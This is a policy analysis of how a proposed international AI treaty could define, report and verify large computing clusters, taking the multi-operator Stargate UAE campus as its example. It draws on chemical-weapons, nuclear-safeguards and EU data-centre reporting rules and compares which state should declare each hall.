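The networked cluster is the best unit for this problem, provided the definition is broad enough. It should include all chips joined, directly or indirectly, by connections above a set speed, and all chips that have worked on the same task, regardless of who owns or runs them. The rule on indirect connections comes from BIS's proposal, and the rule on shared tasks comes from the MIRI draft. A speed threshold alone would leave a loophole, because distributed training can use slower connections. The choice of threshold also affects whether the halls are counted together. If the fiber between them carried 200 Gbit/s, it would join them under MIRI's threshold of 25 Gbit/s but not under BIS's threshold of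 300 Gbit/s.

The MIRI draft might count the two halls as one even without a link between them, since it also groups chips that are "physically co-located." It does not define how close the chips must be. It offers only an example of three servers in the same building, so whether adjoining buildings count would be open to argument.

A treaty that defines the cluster well would still need to say who reports it. BIS put the duty on whoever acquired, developed or possessed the cluster. In the example, neither operator possesses all 120,000 chips, and they may not know how many chips each other has. A treaty could solve this by setting a lower threshold for companies than for states. If every operator with more than 10,000 chips had to tell the UAE its chip count and its outside connections, Emirati officials could add up the chips in the two halls. The UAE would then declare 120,000 chips to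 the treaty body.

MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s makes it almost pointless to divide a cluster to avoid registration. Operators would have to spread 120,000 H100s across 7,500 unconnected sites, and the draft forbids splitting up clusters for that purpose. But such a low threshold also requires a much larger search. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and they allow about two years for registering the smallest ones.

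A treaty with a chip threshold also has to define how chips are counted. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 are far below 100,000, but they would probably exceed that number if the treaty counted H100 equivalents. A treaty that counted physical chips would also become weaker with each new generation, because the same number of chips would provide more computing power.

A treaty could restrict the links between halls as well as record them. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a finished model's answers to its users but would be too slow for efficient training across many groups. OpenAI and Oracle might accept this in halls that only serve customers, but it would rule out using Stargate UAE as one large training cluster.

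### What a declaration of the campus would contain

The MIRI register covers location, chips and connections, but not the operator, the end users or the electricity. BIS's proposal adds changes planned over the next six months. The table combines all of these into a minimum declaration for each hall. The last column is inferred from the companies' announced roles at Stargate UAE.

| Field | What the declaration would give | Who could probably supply it |
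|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates and a plan of the building and hall | Khazna |
| Chip types and counts | Number of each type, serial numbers, and the total in H100 equivalents | G42 as buyer; OpenAI and Oracle as operators |
| Network links | Speed and destination of each connection that leaves the hall | The operators at both ends |
| IT load | Average and peak power drawn by servers and network equipment, without cooling and losses | The operators |
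| Operator | The company's name and the state where it has its headquarters | The operators |
| End users | Each customer above a set share of the hall's chip-hours | The operators |
| Planned changes | New chips, links or operators expected in the next six months | Khazna, G42 and the operators |

In the example of the two halls, inspectors would learn of the combined cluster from the entries on network links. The American operator would list the Emirati hall as the destination of its fiber, and the Emirati operator would list the American hall. If only one of them listed the connection, inspectors would still know which cable to look for. They could use the IT load to roughly check the number of chips.

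The threshold for declaring an end user would work better as a fixed number of chips than as a percentage of the hall's chips, because a fixed number wouldn't rise with the size of the hall. In a hall of 60,000 chips, a 10 percent limit would let a customer use almost 6,000 of them all the time without appearing in the declaration. That is more than the 5,000 chips that Scher and Thiergart consider enough to contribute to a large distributed run.

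Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path to their treaty, which would begin with much less disclosure. The United States and China would confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centers once a year, while other countries would start by volunteering the number of their data centers above an agreed size. That number depends on what counts as one data center. The UAE could honestly report the finished campus as one data center, as one for each building or as one for each operator.

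Under the MIRI draft, the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If the UAE declared a hall run by Oracle, China would learn the hall's location, chip types and network layout. The US government has spent years trying to keep advanced AI chips away from China, so it would probably want to change that clause before the UAE declared anything.

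## How do existing rules treat one site with several operators?

A treaty that required an entry for every hall would still have to define each site's boundaries and decide who reports a substation or cooling plant that several halls share. Chemical and nuclear inspectors have worked with such definitions for decades, and the European Union has collected reports from shared data centers since 2024. The chemical rule defines a site by who controls production, so it would divide the Abu Dhabi campus among its operators. The nuclear rule groups buildings that share services, so it would treat most of the campus as one site. Under the EU rule, the company that manages a building reports on it, even if the servers inside belong to its customers.

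### Chemical plants: one site for each operator

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to declare civilian factories that make or use certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague receives the declarations and sends inspectors. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines three sizes of industrial facility, each of which fits inside the next:

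- A unit is the set of equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical.
- A plant is a "relatively self-contained area, structure or building" with one or more units and some infrastructure of its own, such as a control laboratory.
- A plant site is a local group of one or more plants "under one operational control." It includes common infrastructure such as offices, utilities, waste treatment and warehouses.

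On the campus, a unit might correspond to a group of server racks, a plant to a data hall, and a plant site to all the halls that one company runs, plus the utilities that serve them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't define operational control. For companies in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which later proposed the reporting rule for AI clusters, offers guidance in a 2006 bulletin, *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The bulletin describes the operator as the party likely to be responsible for the budget, profits and costs, production planning and decisions. A company can have operational control without owning the plant, and a plant site can be smaller than the area inside the fence.

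The bulletin also gives a method for drawing the boundary. A company starts with the plant that makes the declared chemical and moves up its organization chart until it reaches the level that holds those responsibilities. It then includes every plant under that level in the same locality, even those that make nothing declarable. Finally, it adds the common infrastructure that supports any of these plants, whether or not the same managers control it.

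This method matters most in chemical parks, where several companies share steam, power and waste treatment. According to the German trade journal CHEManager, the share of outside companies at historic chemical sites has risen in recent years from almost nothing to 25 percent, and is as high as 80 percent at some other sites. Under the American guidance, a tenant's plants don't belong to its neighbor's plant site. Two businesses owned by one corporation also have separate plant sites if they deal with each other by contract and neither takes orders from the other's managers.

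Each company in a park therefore prepares its own declaration. According to BAFA's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, German companies report twice a year to BAFA, the federal export control office, which checks the data and sends them to the OPCW. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) explain the British form, which has separate fields for the site's operator and its owner. A landlord that only supplied steam and land would presumably have nothing of its own to declare, but its boiler house would appear in the declaration of every tenant it served, as part of that tenant's plant site.

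National authorities don't seem to agree fully about buildings that another company controls. The American bulletin allows common infrastructure, including warehouses, to be part of a plant site even when another company controls it. The British notes treat a third party's warehouse as off-site if the plant site's owner has no operational control over it, even when it stands inside the declared perimeter. The British passage deals only with stored chemicals, so the disagreement may be narrow. But it could determine whether a Khazna substation on the campus appears in every operator's declaration or in none.

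Dividing a park by operator also affects which plants reach the reporting threshold. In an example from the UK government (2025), three plants on one site make 50, 30 and 45 kg of a chemical on one of the convention's lists. The site's total of 125 kg exceeds the 100 kg threshold, so the company fills in a record for each plant. If three independent companies ran those plants instead, each plant would be a separate plant site below 100 kg, and none of the companies would have to declare its plant. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), states must also report national totals above the same threshold, so the 125 kg might appear there, but without a location.

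The two neighboring halls with 60,000 chips each would escape a 100,000-chip threshold in the same way, even with a fast link between them. The treaty body could at least learn from a national total that the UAE had 120,000 more chips than its site declarations showed, if the UAE collected figures from companies below the threshold.

A rule based on operational control would also make the number of sites depend on how companies organize themselves. G42, Core42 and Khazna belong to one group, but if they worked together only by contract, they would count as separate under the American guidance. The Bureau of Industry and Security discourages companies from dividing their plants too finely, warning in its bulletin that 20 plant sites would be hard to justify on a complex with four business groups and that each site might face its own inspection. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold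 might accept that risk.

The convention's rules on jurisdiction, not its plant-site definition, determine which country declares an American company's hall in Abu Dhabi.

### Nuclear sites: one map and several accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its standard safeguards agreement applies to facilities. A facility is a reactor, a critical facility (a very low-power reactor for experiments), a conversion, fabrication, reprocessing or enrichment plant, a separate storage installation, or any other location that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Facility* cites this definition for both the American safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access.

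An effective kilogram takes account of how useful the material could be for weapons. For plutonium, it is an ordinary kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 400 kg of uranium enriched to 5 percent counts as one effective kilogram. The H100 equivalent similarly converts chips of different power into one unit.

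The Additional Protocol extends reporting from facilities to the sites around them. A site is the area that the state marks out around a facility, together with nearby installations "for the provision or use of essential services." The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) lists electrical substations, cooling towers and water treatment among the installations to include. An adjacent building that provides an essential service belongs to the site even if it lies outside the usual boundary, and its ownership should not affect whether it is included. The IAEA recommends that the state explain any oddly shaped boundary, such as one that seems to avoid a particular building.

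The definition is broad because the IAEA wants to know that nobody is hiding nuclear work next to a declared facility in order to use its staff, equipment and services. A secret data hall connected to a declared hall's substation would be a close equivalent.

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) requires the state to supply a map of the site and describe every building on it, including the building's use and its contents if they aren't obvious. The IAEA guidelines give a sample declaration for a research center in the fictional country of Ruritania. The declaration's 26 entries include a small enrichment facility, a research reactor, a cafeteria and four security gates.

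One Ruritanian building houses an enrichment development center, and another agency leases about a third of the space. The whole building still counts as part of the site and is listed in a single entry. When the agency expands to half the building, Ruritania reports the change in its next annual update. Three other buildings once housed research on uranium ore, but Ruritania has since sold them to private companies that do unrelated work. They are no longer part of the site, and an attachment explains why.

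A building can be on the site map without being part of the nuclear accounts, as Ruritania's cafeteria would be. In the EU, operators keep those accounts under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). They keep them for each "material balance area," an area where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and can take stock of what is inside. The operator adds all recorded changes to the last stocktaking to get the book inventory, then compares it with a new physical count. The difference is called "material unaccounted for."

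The same regulation divides responsibility for the site description. The member state appoints a site representative, who collects the information and submits it on time. Each operator is responsible for the accuracy of the information about its own installation, and the member state is responsible for the information about buildings that contain no nuclear material.

The nuclear rule would treat the American and Emirati halls in Abu Dhabi as one site, along with their substation and cooling plant. Khazna could act as site representative because it would know the buildings best. Oracle and G42 could each be responsible for the chips in the halls they run, and the UAE for the buildings without AI chips. An inspector who found a hall missing from the site map would have evidence of a violation even without knowing who ran the hall.

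The planned redesign would limit this advantage. The IAEA accepts sites made up of separate areas, but it expects most sites to be continuous, so halls in different emirates with their own power and cooling would probably count as separate sites.

The rule would also cover buildings that have nothing to do with advanced AI. A hall of ordinary storage servers would count as part of the site if it used the same cooling plant, because the definition covers buildings that use essential services as well as those that provide them. Its operator would then have to explain the building's purpose to a treaty body.

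### EU data centers: the building's manager reports for its customers

Of the three rules, only the EU's was written for data centers, although its purpose is to measure energy use and sustainability. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (European Commission, 2024) requires operators to report each year on data centers whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kW. Each of the 100 MW buildings at Stargate UAE would be about 200 times that threshold.

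The regulation distinguishes three kinds of data center:

- In an enterprise data center, one company runs everything for its own needs.
- In a colocation data center, customers install and manage their own servers. The operator manages the building and sells them space, power and cooling.
- In a co-hosting data center, the operator provides the servers too, and customers run their services and applications on them.

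In all three, the data center operator files the report. "Operator" means something different here than in the rest of the discussion, because a colocation operator manages the building and leaves the servers to its customers. If a Paris landlord rented halls to Microsoft and Oracle, the landlord would report on both companies' equipment, and could collect their figures through what the regulation calls an "anonymous internal reporting mechanism."

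According to the regulation's preamble, the operator of each data center on a campus files a separate report, although one data center may consist of several buildings. Two companies that managed neighboring buildings would therefore file two reports, while one company that managed both might be able to treat them as one data center.

EUDCA, the European data center industry association, counts 31 items in each report. Seven describe the data center, 18 measure energy and sustainability, two give server and storage capacity, and four cover data traffic. According to EUDCA, operators have the information for the first 25, but colocation operators have no access to the data for the last six and would have to change their relationships with customers to get it.

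In January 2024, before the regulation was final, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) argued that tenants' data should not be compulsory until 2026. It said it was unclear whether customers could share aggregated data with the building's operator and how confidential data would be protected. The regulation, dated two months later, gave operators some of that time. For the first two reporting rounds, in September 2024 and May 2025, a colocation operator that could not gather enough data for the server and storage figures had to estimate and report what percentage of the computer room floor its data covered.

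The exemption was wider in the first round, when an operator could leave out 11 of the 18 energy and sustainability indicators for technical reasons if it explained why. These included the data center's total energy consumption and the energy used by its computing equipment, the two figures an inspector would most want when checking declared chips. An operator could comply fully in 2024 without providing either, so even a high response rate would be weak evidence of good data. Outsiders cannot check individual reports, because the European Commission and the member states keep them confidential and publish only aggregated figures.

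A March 2026 draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), would amend the 2024 regulation and establish a common rating scheme for data centers. The Commission had not adopted or endorsed it at that point.

If the UAE copied the 2024 rules, Khazna would probably report for any hall where a customer installed its own servers. Khazna would know about every building it managed and could report a new tenant at once. But it would depend on Oracle or Microsoft for the chip counts and couldn't easily check them.

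Stargate UAE fits the EU's categories poorly. A colocation customer "owns and manages" its servers. At Stargate, G42 probably owns at least some of the chips, while OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to run them, so none of the three clearly does both. Co-hosting requires one company to manage both the building and the servers, and the cluster doesn't clearly meet that condition either. A treaty that borrowed these definitions would have to cover halls where one company owns the chips, another runs them and a third manages the building.

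### The same three buildings under each rule

Suppose Khazna manages three neighboring buildings, Halls A, B and C, that share a substation and cooling plant. An American company runs 60,000 AI chips in Hall A, an Emirati company runs 60,000 in Hall B, and a third company runs ordinary storage servers in Hall C. Each company owns its equipment. The table shows how each rule would treat this hypothetical campus if the rule covered AI chips.

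| | Chemical rule | Nuclear rule | EU data center rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | One plant site for Hall A and another for Hall B | One site with all three halls | One or more data centers under Khazna's management |
| Substation and cooling plant | Part of both plant sites under the American guidance | Separate entries on the site's map | Part of Khazna's report |
| Hall C | Left out | On the map, but without a chip account | Reported if its equipment needs at least 500 kW |
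| Source of the chip counts | Each operator | Each operator, for its own account | Khazna, from its customers |

The nuclear rule would give inspectors the most complete picture of the campus, but it has a weakness that the table doesn't show. A nuclear site exists only where there is at least one facility or other covered location. If a treaty set the threshold for a facility at 100,000 chips per hall, neither Hall A nor Hall B would qualify. Their chips would not be counted together just because the halls share cooling, so there would be no site to map.

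A treaty could avoid this by using different tests for different purposes. The networked cluster could determine whether a declaration is needed. If a fast link joined the halls, all 120,000 chips would be counted together and would exceed the threshold. Shared services could determine which buildings go on the site map, and operational control could determine which company keeps each account. The three tests are compatible because the site map would not have to follow the boundaries between companies.

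### Can rules for chemicals work for computing?

Computing work can pass from one customer to another in seconds, while chemicals and nuclear material take time to move. A skeptic could therefore argue that a declaration of a data hall would be out of date before anyone read it.

This objection is much weaker against declaring the chips than against declaring their use. The chips in a hall have serial numbers and stay in their racks when the work changes. Operational control, as the American chemical guidance describes it, is also fairly stable, because it depends on budgets and planning. If Oracle rented 20,000 chips to another company for one night, Oracle would still run the hall and the site's boundary would not change.

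Some chemical plants make differently regulated chemicals on the same process line at different times. The OPCW handbook calls these "mixed plants", and the state declares each one under every set of rules that applies to it. The American guidance adds that a company should normally declare the whole building, not just the equipment that handled the listed chemical. For some chemicals, a plant site remains declarable if its production exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years. A treaty could treat data halls the same way. A hall used to train one very large model would then remain declarable as a training hall for three years, even if it was mostly used to answer customers' questions during that time.

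The chemical rules on timing would be harder to copy. States declare the past year's activities within 90 days of its end and the next year's plans at least 60 days before it begins. If a company adds an activity to its plans, the state must give notice five days before it starts. Five days' notice would work for an honest company, which would know about a large training run well in advance, but it would do little against a dishonest one. In five days, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could perform about 10²⁶ operations at the chips' rated speed, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

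Computing work also leaves less evidence than nuclear work. The Model Protocol allows IAEA inspectors to take environmental samples, which can reveal nuclear work after it has stopped. A chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as after a legal one, so inspectors would need logs, network records or a copy of the work to rerun. The operator would control most of these unless someone else had installed the recording equipment.

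Nuclear accounting shows that inspectors can work with interchangeable goods. Some countries attach conditions to the uranium they sell, but once a plant mixes it with uranium from elsewhere, nobody can tell which atoms came from which seller. The European Commission regulation allows operators to transfer a condition to an equivalent quantity of material or to divide it in proportion to the mixture. With permission, they can also account for the mixed material as one pool. Two companies that shared 120,000 chips could likewise record that one was entitled to 70,000 and the other to 50,000, without tracking which chips did which job. Those records would be enough for a limit on each company's share of computing power, but not for a ban on a particular kind of training.

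For such a ban, inspectors would need accounts of chip-hours, and the necessary accuracy depends on the treaty's limit. If Hall A contains 60,000 H100s, they provide 43.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 281,000 chip-hours at the chips' rated speed, or 0.65 percent of the total. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for more than 99.3 percent of the hall's chip-hours, which would be difficult in a hall with many customers, idle periods and repairs.

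If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2024 American reporting proposal, a hidden run would take about 28 million chip-hours, or 65 percent of the hall's capacity for the month. Even rough accounts should reveal a gap of that size. But an operator could spread the same run over a year and use only about 5 percent of the hall's capacity. Chips run below their rated speed in real training, so the run would take more chip-hours and be somewhat easier to notice. The speed of computing is a serious problem for a treaty with a limit as low as MIRI's, but it is more manageable for a treaty that covers only the largest runs.

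## Which state should make the declaration?

A treaty could require the host state, the operator's home state, or the state that controls the servers to declare a data hall. It could also require reports from two states, which would then be compared. All four rules would currently assign a hall that G42 runs in Abu Dhabi to the UAE, but they would assign a hall run by OpenAI and Oracle to different governments. The chemical and missile treaties offer precedents for each rule. On balance, these precedents support making the host state the main declarant, with a second report from the operator's home state as a check.

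### The host state declares everything on its territory

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats civilian chemical plants this way. Article VI, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*, requires each state to accept verification of the listed chemicals and facilities on its territory "or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control" and to make annual declarations about them. The article makes no exception for foreign owners. If an AI treaty used the same wording, the UAE would declare an Oracle hall in Abu Dhabi, and the United States would declare the servers that Core42 runs in Texas.

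The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* gives a practical reason for this wording. The older treaty on biological weapons applied "jurisdiction or control" to the weapons themselves. International law is fairly clear about which places a state governs, but less clear about when a state controls an object. The negotiators could not agree, for example, whether a state controls a chemical agent made abroad by a company that the state partly owns. They applied the words to places instead, so that a state answers for what is in them no matter who owns it.

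Core42's data center in Texas would raise almost the same dispute again, because an Abu Dhabi state fund owns shares in Core42's parent company, G42. A treaty that assigned declarations by location would not need to settle it. The United States would declare the data center because it is in Texas.

The best argument for the host-state rule is that a building has one location, which rarely changes. If every host state joins the treaty, each hall appears in exactly one declaration. The host can also enforce the duty directly. If an operator refused to count its chips, Emirati officials could enter the hall or cut off its electricity, whereas American officials would need Emirati permission to do either.

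A rule that the host state declares works less well for reporting how the chips are used, because the UAE would have to get that information from the operator. If OpenAI spread a training run over several countries, the UAE would see only part of it, and the treaty body would have to recognize that entries from different governments described the same run.

### The home state declares what its companies operate

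The closest precedent for this rule is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The data accompanying the treaty covered all such missiles "possessed by the Parties" (U.S. Department of State, *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987), regardless of which country they were in.

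All 429 of the deployed American missiles were in allied countries. Richter's table in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* lists 182 in West Germany, 119 in the United Kingdom, 108 in Italy and 20 in Belgium. The United States alone declared all of them. The Netherlands, which had a missile base but no missiles yet, still signed the allies' agreement on inspections, presumably because the treaty's definition of a "basing country" also covers countries that host only launchers or support structures.

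The allies signed that agreement three days after the treaty was signed. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's text, *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, they allowed Soviet inspections on their territory but accepted only the treaty obligations they expressly undertook. The United States remained "fully responsible" to the Soviet Union for American facilities in their countries.

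For AI, the best argument for a home-state rule is that a company can monitor its worldwide operations from its headquarters. If OpenAI trained one model in Abu Dhabi, Texas and Norway at the same time, the United States could collect the company's records and declare the whole run in a single entry. Under a host-state rule, each state would see only the part of the run on its own territory.

Even so, this model suits company-run servers less well than it suited missiles. The missiles belonged to the American armed forces, whose commanders could count them or order them home, whereas Oracle is a private company. The US government doesn't own the chips at Stargate UAE, and G42 probably owns at least some of them. To check a chip count, the US government might have to compel an Emirati subsidiary of Oracle to produce records about G42's property in a Khazna building.

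The military exception is narrow under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A host state has a lighter duty to report chemical weapons on its territory if another state owns them, possesses them, and has jurisdiction or control over the site. A hall run by OpenAI and Oracle would meet none of these conditions, because neither company is a state and the hall is not an American base. A server room that the US Air Force owned and ran at Al Dhafra Air Base could meet all three.

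The convention does require states to apply their penal laws to forbidden acts committed anywhere by "natural persons, possessing [their] nationality," as quoted by the Hong Kong Legislative Council. This duty covers an American engineer who makes chemical weapons in Abu Dhabi, but not the engineer's employer. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site describes leaving out companies as a compromise, reached partly because governments disagree more about the nationality of companies than about the nationality of people.

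Many states were slow to adopt even this limited rule. In an early review of national laws, the OPCW found only 18 that covered nationals abroad as the convention required. An AI treaty could divide duties in the same way. The United States would punish an American who ran a forbidden training job in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE would declare the data hall.

### The state that controls the servers declares

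The third rule would assign the declaration according to who can actually operate the servers or shut them down, regardless of where companies are registered. The best argument for it is that the state with this control can correct a false declaration. Using a shell company in another country would not change which state has to declare.

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a version of this test to places. According to the American analysis, a state controls its military and government facilities abroad and any territory it occupies. The test makes sense where the host state can't enter freely. G42's proposed "digital embassies" for foreign governments' data could become such places if the UAE gave a whole hall protections like those of an embassy. Only the foreign government could then count the chips inside.

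Several parties have some control over a commercial hall. The UAE can cut off the power. Oracle's administrators in Texas might be able to lock everyone out of the servers, and the US government could threaten Oracle with penalties or stop shipments of replacement chips. A treaty could base the declaration on physical access, but the UAE would then declare nearly every hall, as under the host-state rule. Basing it on control of the administrator accounts would usually give the same result as the home-state rule.

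The control rule therefore adds little for ordinary company halls. It is more useful as an exception for foreign bases and government facilities that the host state can't enter.

### Both states declare and the treaty body compares the reports

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires both states to report in some cases. Under the OPCW's *Article III*, if one state has abandoned chemical weapons on another's territory, the territorial state declares what is there and the state that abandoned them declares what it left. If one state owns a stockpile on another's territory, the owner must submit a full inventory and the host must report the stockpile too. According to the OPCW's *A. Declarations*, the host must make arrangements with the other state to ensure that the declarations are made. If the host can't meet this duty, it must explain why.

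The convention also gives both states a full duty to see that abandoned weapons are destroyed, and neither state is excused if the other refuses. The state that abandoned the weapons must provide the money and technical help. An AI treaty could likewise hold both the host and home states responsible for a hall missing from the declaration, but require the home state to obtain the operator's records.

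Suppose the UAE and the United States both declare the chips in the same Oracle hall, and the UAE reports 60,000 while the United States reports 58,500. If the treaty body added the two figures, it would get 118,500, almost twice the real number. But if both reports contain serial numbers, it can match 58,500 chips, count each of them once and ask about the other 1,500. Those may be spares in a storeroom that Oracle left out, or working chips that Oracle wanted to hide. If Oracle was hiding them, the treaty body would have found them by comparing the reports, before an inspector arrived.

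The best argument for having both states report is that a chip neither of them declares may go unnoticed for years. Any duplicates this creates are easy to remove from the total.

The second report is only useful if it draws on different evidence from the first. If both governments copied their figures from the same Oracle spreadsheet, the reports would match even when Oracle was wrong. The UAE could build its count from import records, building plans and electricity readings, while the United States could use export records and the operator's own inventory. Two reports would also put more of a company's trade secrets in government files, which is a reason to limit the home state's report to what a comparison needs.

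A treaty that limited each country's computing power would need a separate rule for whose limit a hall counts against. Suppose the UAE may have 500,000 chips, and American companies run 200,000 in Abu Dhabi. If those chips counted against the Emirati limit, G42 could have only 300,000. The UAE would probably object and ask for the chips to count as American. The treaty could count them that way and still require the UAE to declare them. If declaring chips always used up part of a country's own limit, each government would have a reason to leave shared halls for the other to declare.

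### Three halls under the four rules

The table shows how the rules would apply to three hypothetical halls, assuming that the United States and the UAE have both joined the treaty. OpenAI and Oracle run the servers in the first hall. Core42 runs the servers in the second and rents computing time to an American customer. An Emirati ministry owns and runs the third.

| Rule | OpenAI and Oracle hall | Core42 hall with an American customer | UAE government hall |
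|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | UAE. Possible gap: how the chips are used | UAE. Possible gap: the customer's work | UAE |
| Home state | United States. Possible gap: servers run by an Emirati subsidiary | UAE. Possible gap: the customer's work | UAE |
| Actual control | Disputed. Double count if both states claim control; gap if neither does | UAE, unless the customer controls the servers | UAE |
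| Both states | UAE and United States. Double count until the reports are matched | UAE only, because it is both host and home state | UAE only. No second report to compare |

Under the home-state rule, the rental contract determines which state declares the Core42 hall. If the customer rented an empty hall for its own servers instead of buying computing time, the United States would become the home state. Two halls with the same chips and the same American user could therefore be declared by different states.

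The United States would also have no duty to report the customer's work in a hall that Core42 ran. A treaty could close this gap by requiring states to report very large computing jobs that their companies run abroad, whoever owns the data center. Belfield's proposal for such reports covers only foreign data centers owned by American companies, so it wouldn't be enough here.

All four rules would make the same state declare the government hall, so no other state would report on it. American export records could provide some outside evidence, since Emirati government agencies can receive American AI chips without a license. If a treaty exempted military halls, as some governments would probably want, none of the four rules would require any state to declare them.

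### When the company, the tenant or the location changes

G42 may become an American company by April 2027, when its current export approval is due to expire. If it did so while running 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi, and the servers and staff stayed the same, the UAE would still declare all the chips under the host-state rule. Under the home-state rule, the United States would declare them instead. It would also take over from the UAE in declaring Core42's roughly 80 MW of data centers in Texas and New York, if G42's subsidiaries changed nationality with it.

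A government could use the change to evade a limit. If each country's limit covered its own companies, the UAE could free up room for 100,000 new chips through a share sale. The parties would also have to agree on what makes a company American, which the July 2026 export rule doesn't define.

Under the rule of actual control, little would change unless the new owners replaced the people who ran the servers. Under the two-report rule, the UAE would keep declaring the hall and the United States would start declaring it too, so the change of ownership would add a check.

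A much larger change of this kind affected the INF Treaty when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Both sides had already destroyed their missiles, but the inspection rights still had years to run. Sites open to inspection were now in six new states. The United States had to work out with the successor governments how costs would be paid, where inspectors would enter and how to set up new communications links.

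An AI treaty could prepare for such changes with a handover rule. The old declarant would remain responsible until the new one confirmed in writing that it had taken over, and both would report the hall for the first 90 days. A company's chips would then stay declared even if its nationality changed.

Subletting causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose Oracle runs 60,000 chips and hands over 20,000 of them to a French company, which uses its own staff and controls the servers. The UAE, as host state, still declares all 60,000. Under the home-state rule, the United States declares 40,000 and France has to declare the rest. If France hasn't joined the treaty, the home-state declarations omit a third of the hall's chips. If both host and home states reported, the treaty body would see 60,000 chips in the Emirati report and 40,000 in the American one, and could ask who runs the other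 20,000.

Later phases of the campus may be built elsewhere, as Reuters' sources expect. This would hardly affect the choice of declarant if they stayed in the UAE. Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Ajman are emirates of one state, so the same government would declare halls in all three. The home-state rule would work better if an American company moved a phase across a border, because the United States would remain the declarant even though the host state had changed.

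In either case, the treaty would need to allow additions to its list of sites. The INF Treaty barred both sides from adding or moving sites, except those for destroying missiles. That worked for a treaty meant to eliminate every missile it covered, but a list that includes a campus still under construction would need frequent updates.

### When one of the states is outside the treaty

Suppose an American company runs 60,000 chips in one hall in Abu Dhabi and G42, an Emirati company, runs 60,000 in another. The table shows which halls would appear in a declaration if one government stayed out of the treaty.

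| Treaty members | Host state | Home state | Actual control | Both states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and UAE | Both halls | Both halls | Both halls, if the governments agree on who controls them | Both halls, with two reports on the American-run one |
| UAE, but not the United States | Both halls | G42's hall | G42's hall, and possibly the American-run one | Both halls, with one report each |
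| United States, but not the UAE | Neither hall | The American-run hall | Possibly the American-run hall | The American-run hall, with one report |

If only the UAE joined, the host-state rule would still work in principle. The UAE would have to obtain the data from an American company without the US government's help, but it could make reporting a condition of operating there. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains a similar rule for chemical inspections. If a site is on a member's territory but a nonmember state controls it, the member has to do everything necessary to make an inspection possible.

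If only the United States joined, the host-state rule would leave out the entire campus. For chemical inspections, the annex also requires a member with a facility in a nonmember's territory to take all necessary measures to get inspectors in. A member that can't secure access only has to show that it took those measures, whether the nonmember is the host or the state in control. A company could exploit such a rule by building in a country that was likely to refuse inspectors.

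Under a treaty between the United States and China, the UAE would be in the position described in the third row of the table. Talks between the two countries in autumn 2026 make such a treaty worth planning for. In September, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither exchange was a treaty or dealt with who would declare the Abu Dhabi campus.

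The two governments could not impose a duty on the UAE. Under Article 35 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates an obligation for a third state only if its parties intend to create one and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. An Emirati minister's speech welcoming the treaty would not be enough. Under Article 37, the parties would normally need the UAE's consent to change the obligation later. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

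The INF Treaty followed the same principle. Besides their agreement with the United States, the five allied countries exchanged notes with the Soviet Union, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*. East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where Soviet missiles stood, exchanged notes with the United States to permit American inspections. A document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives shows that Belgium's parliament had to approve both the agreement and the notes. The allies' agreement with the United States took effect on June 1, 1988, the same day as the treaty, according to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (1991).

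The UAE could ask for similar documents with Washington and Beijing, listing the information it would provide, who could see it, and which duties it did not accept. The United States also promised the INF allies that it would not propose or accept changes to the inspection rules that affected them without their consent. The UAE would have good reason to want the same promise, since two much larger powers could otherwise rewrite the terms.

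Such documents might still leave out G42's own halls. During the INF talks, West Germany had 72 Pershing IA missiles whose nuclear warheads belonged to the United States. The Soviet Union wanted to include those warheads, but the United States refused because the treaty was supposed to cover only American and Soviet systems. Chancellor Helmut Kohl then announced that West Germany would dismantle the missiles if the two superpowers scrapped theirs, which Richter considers essential to the final agreement. West Germany destroyed the missiles on its own, outside the treaty's verification system.

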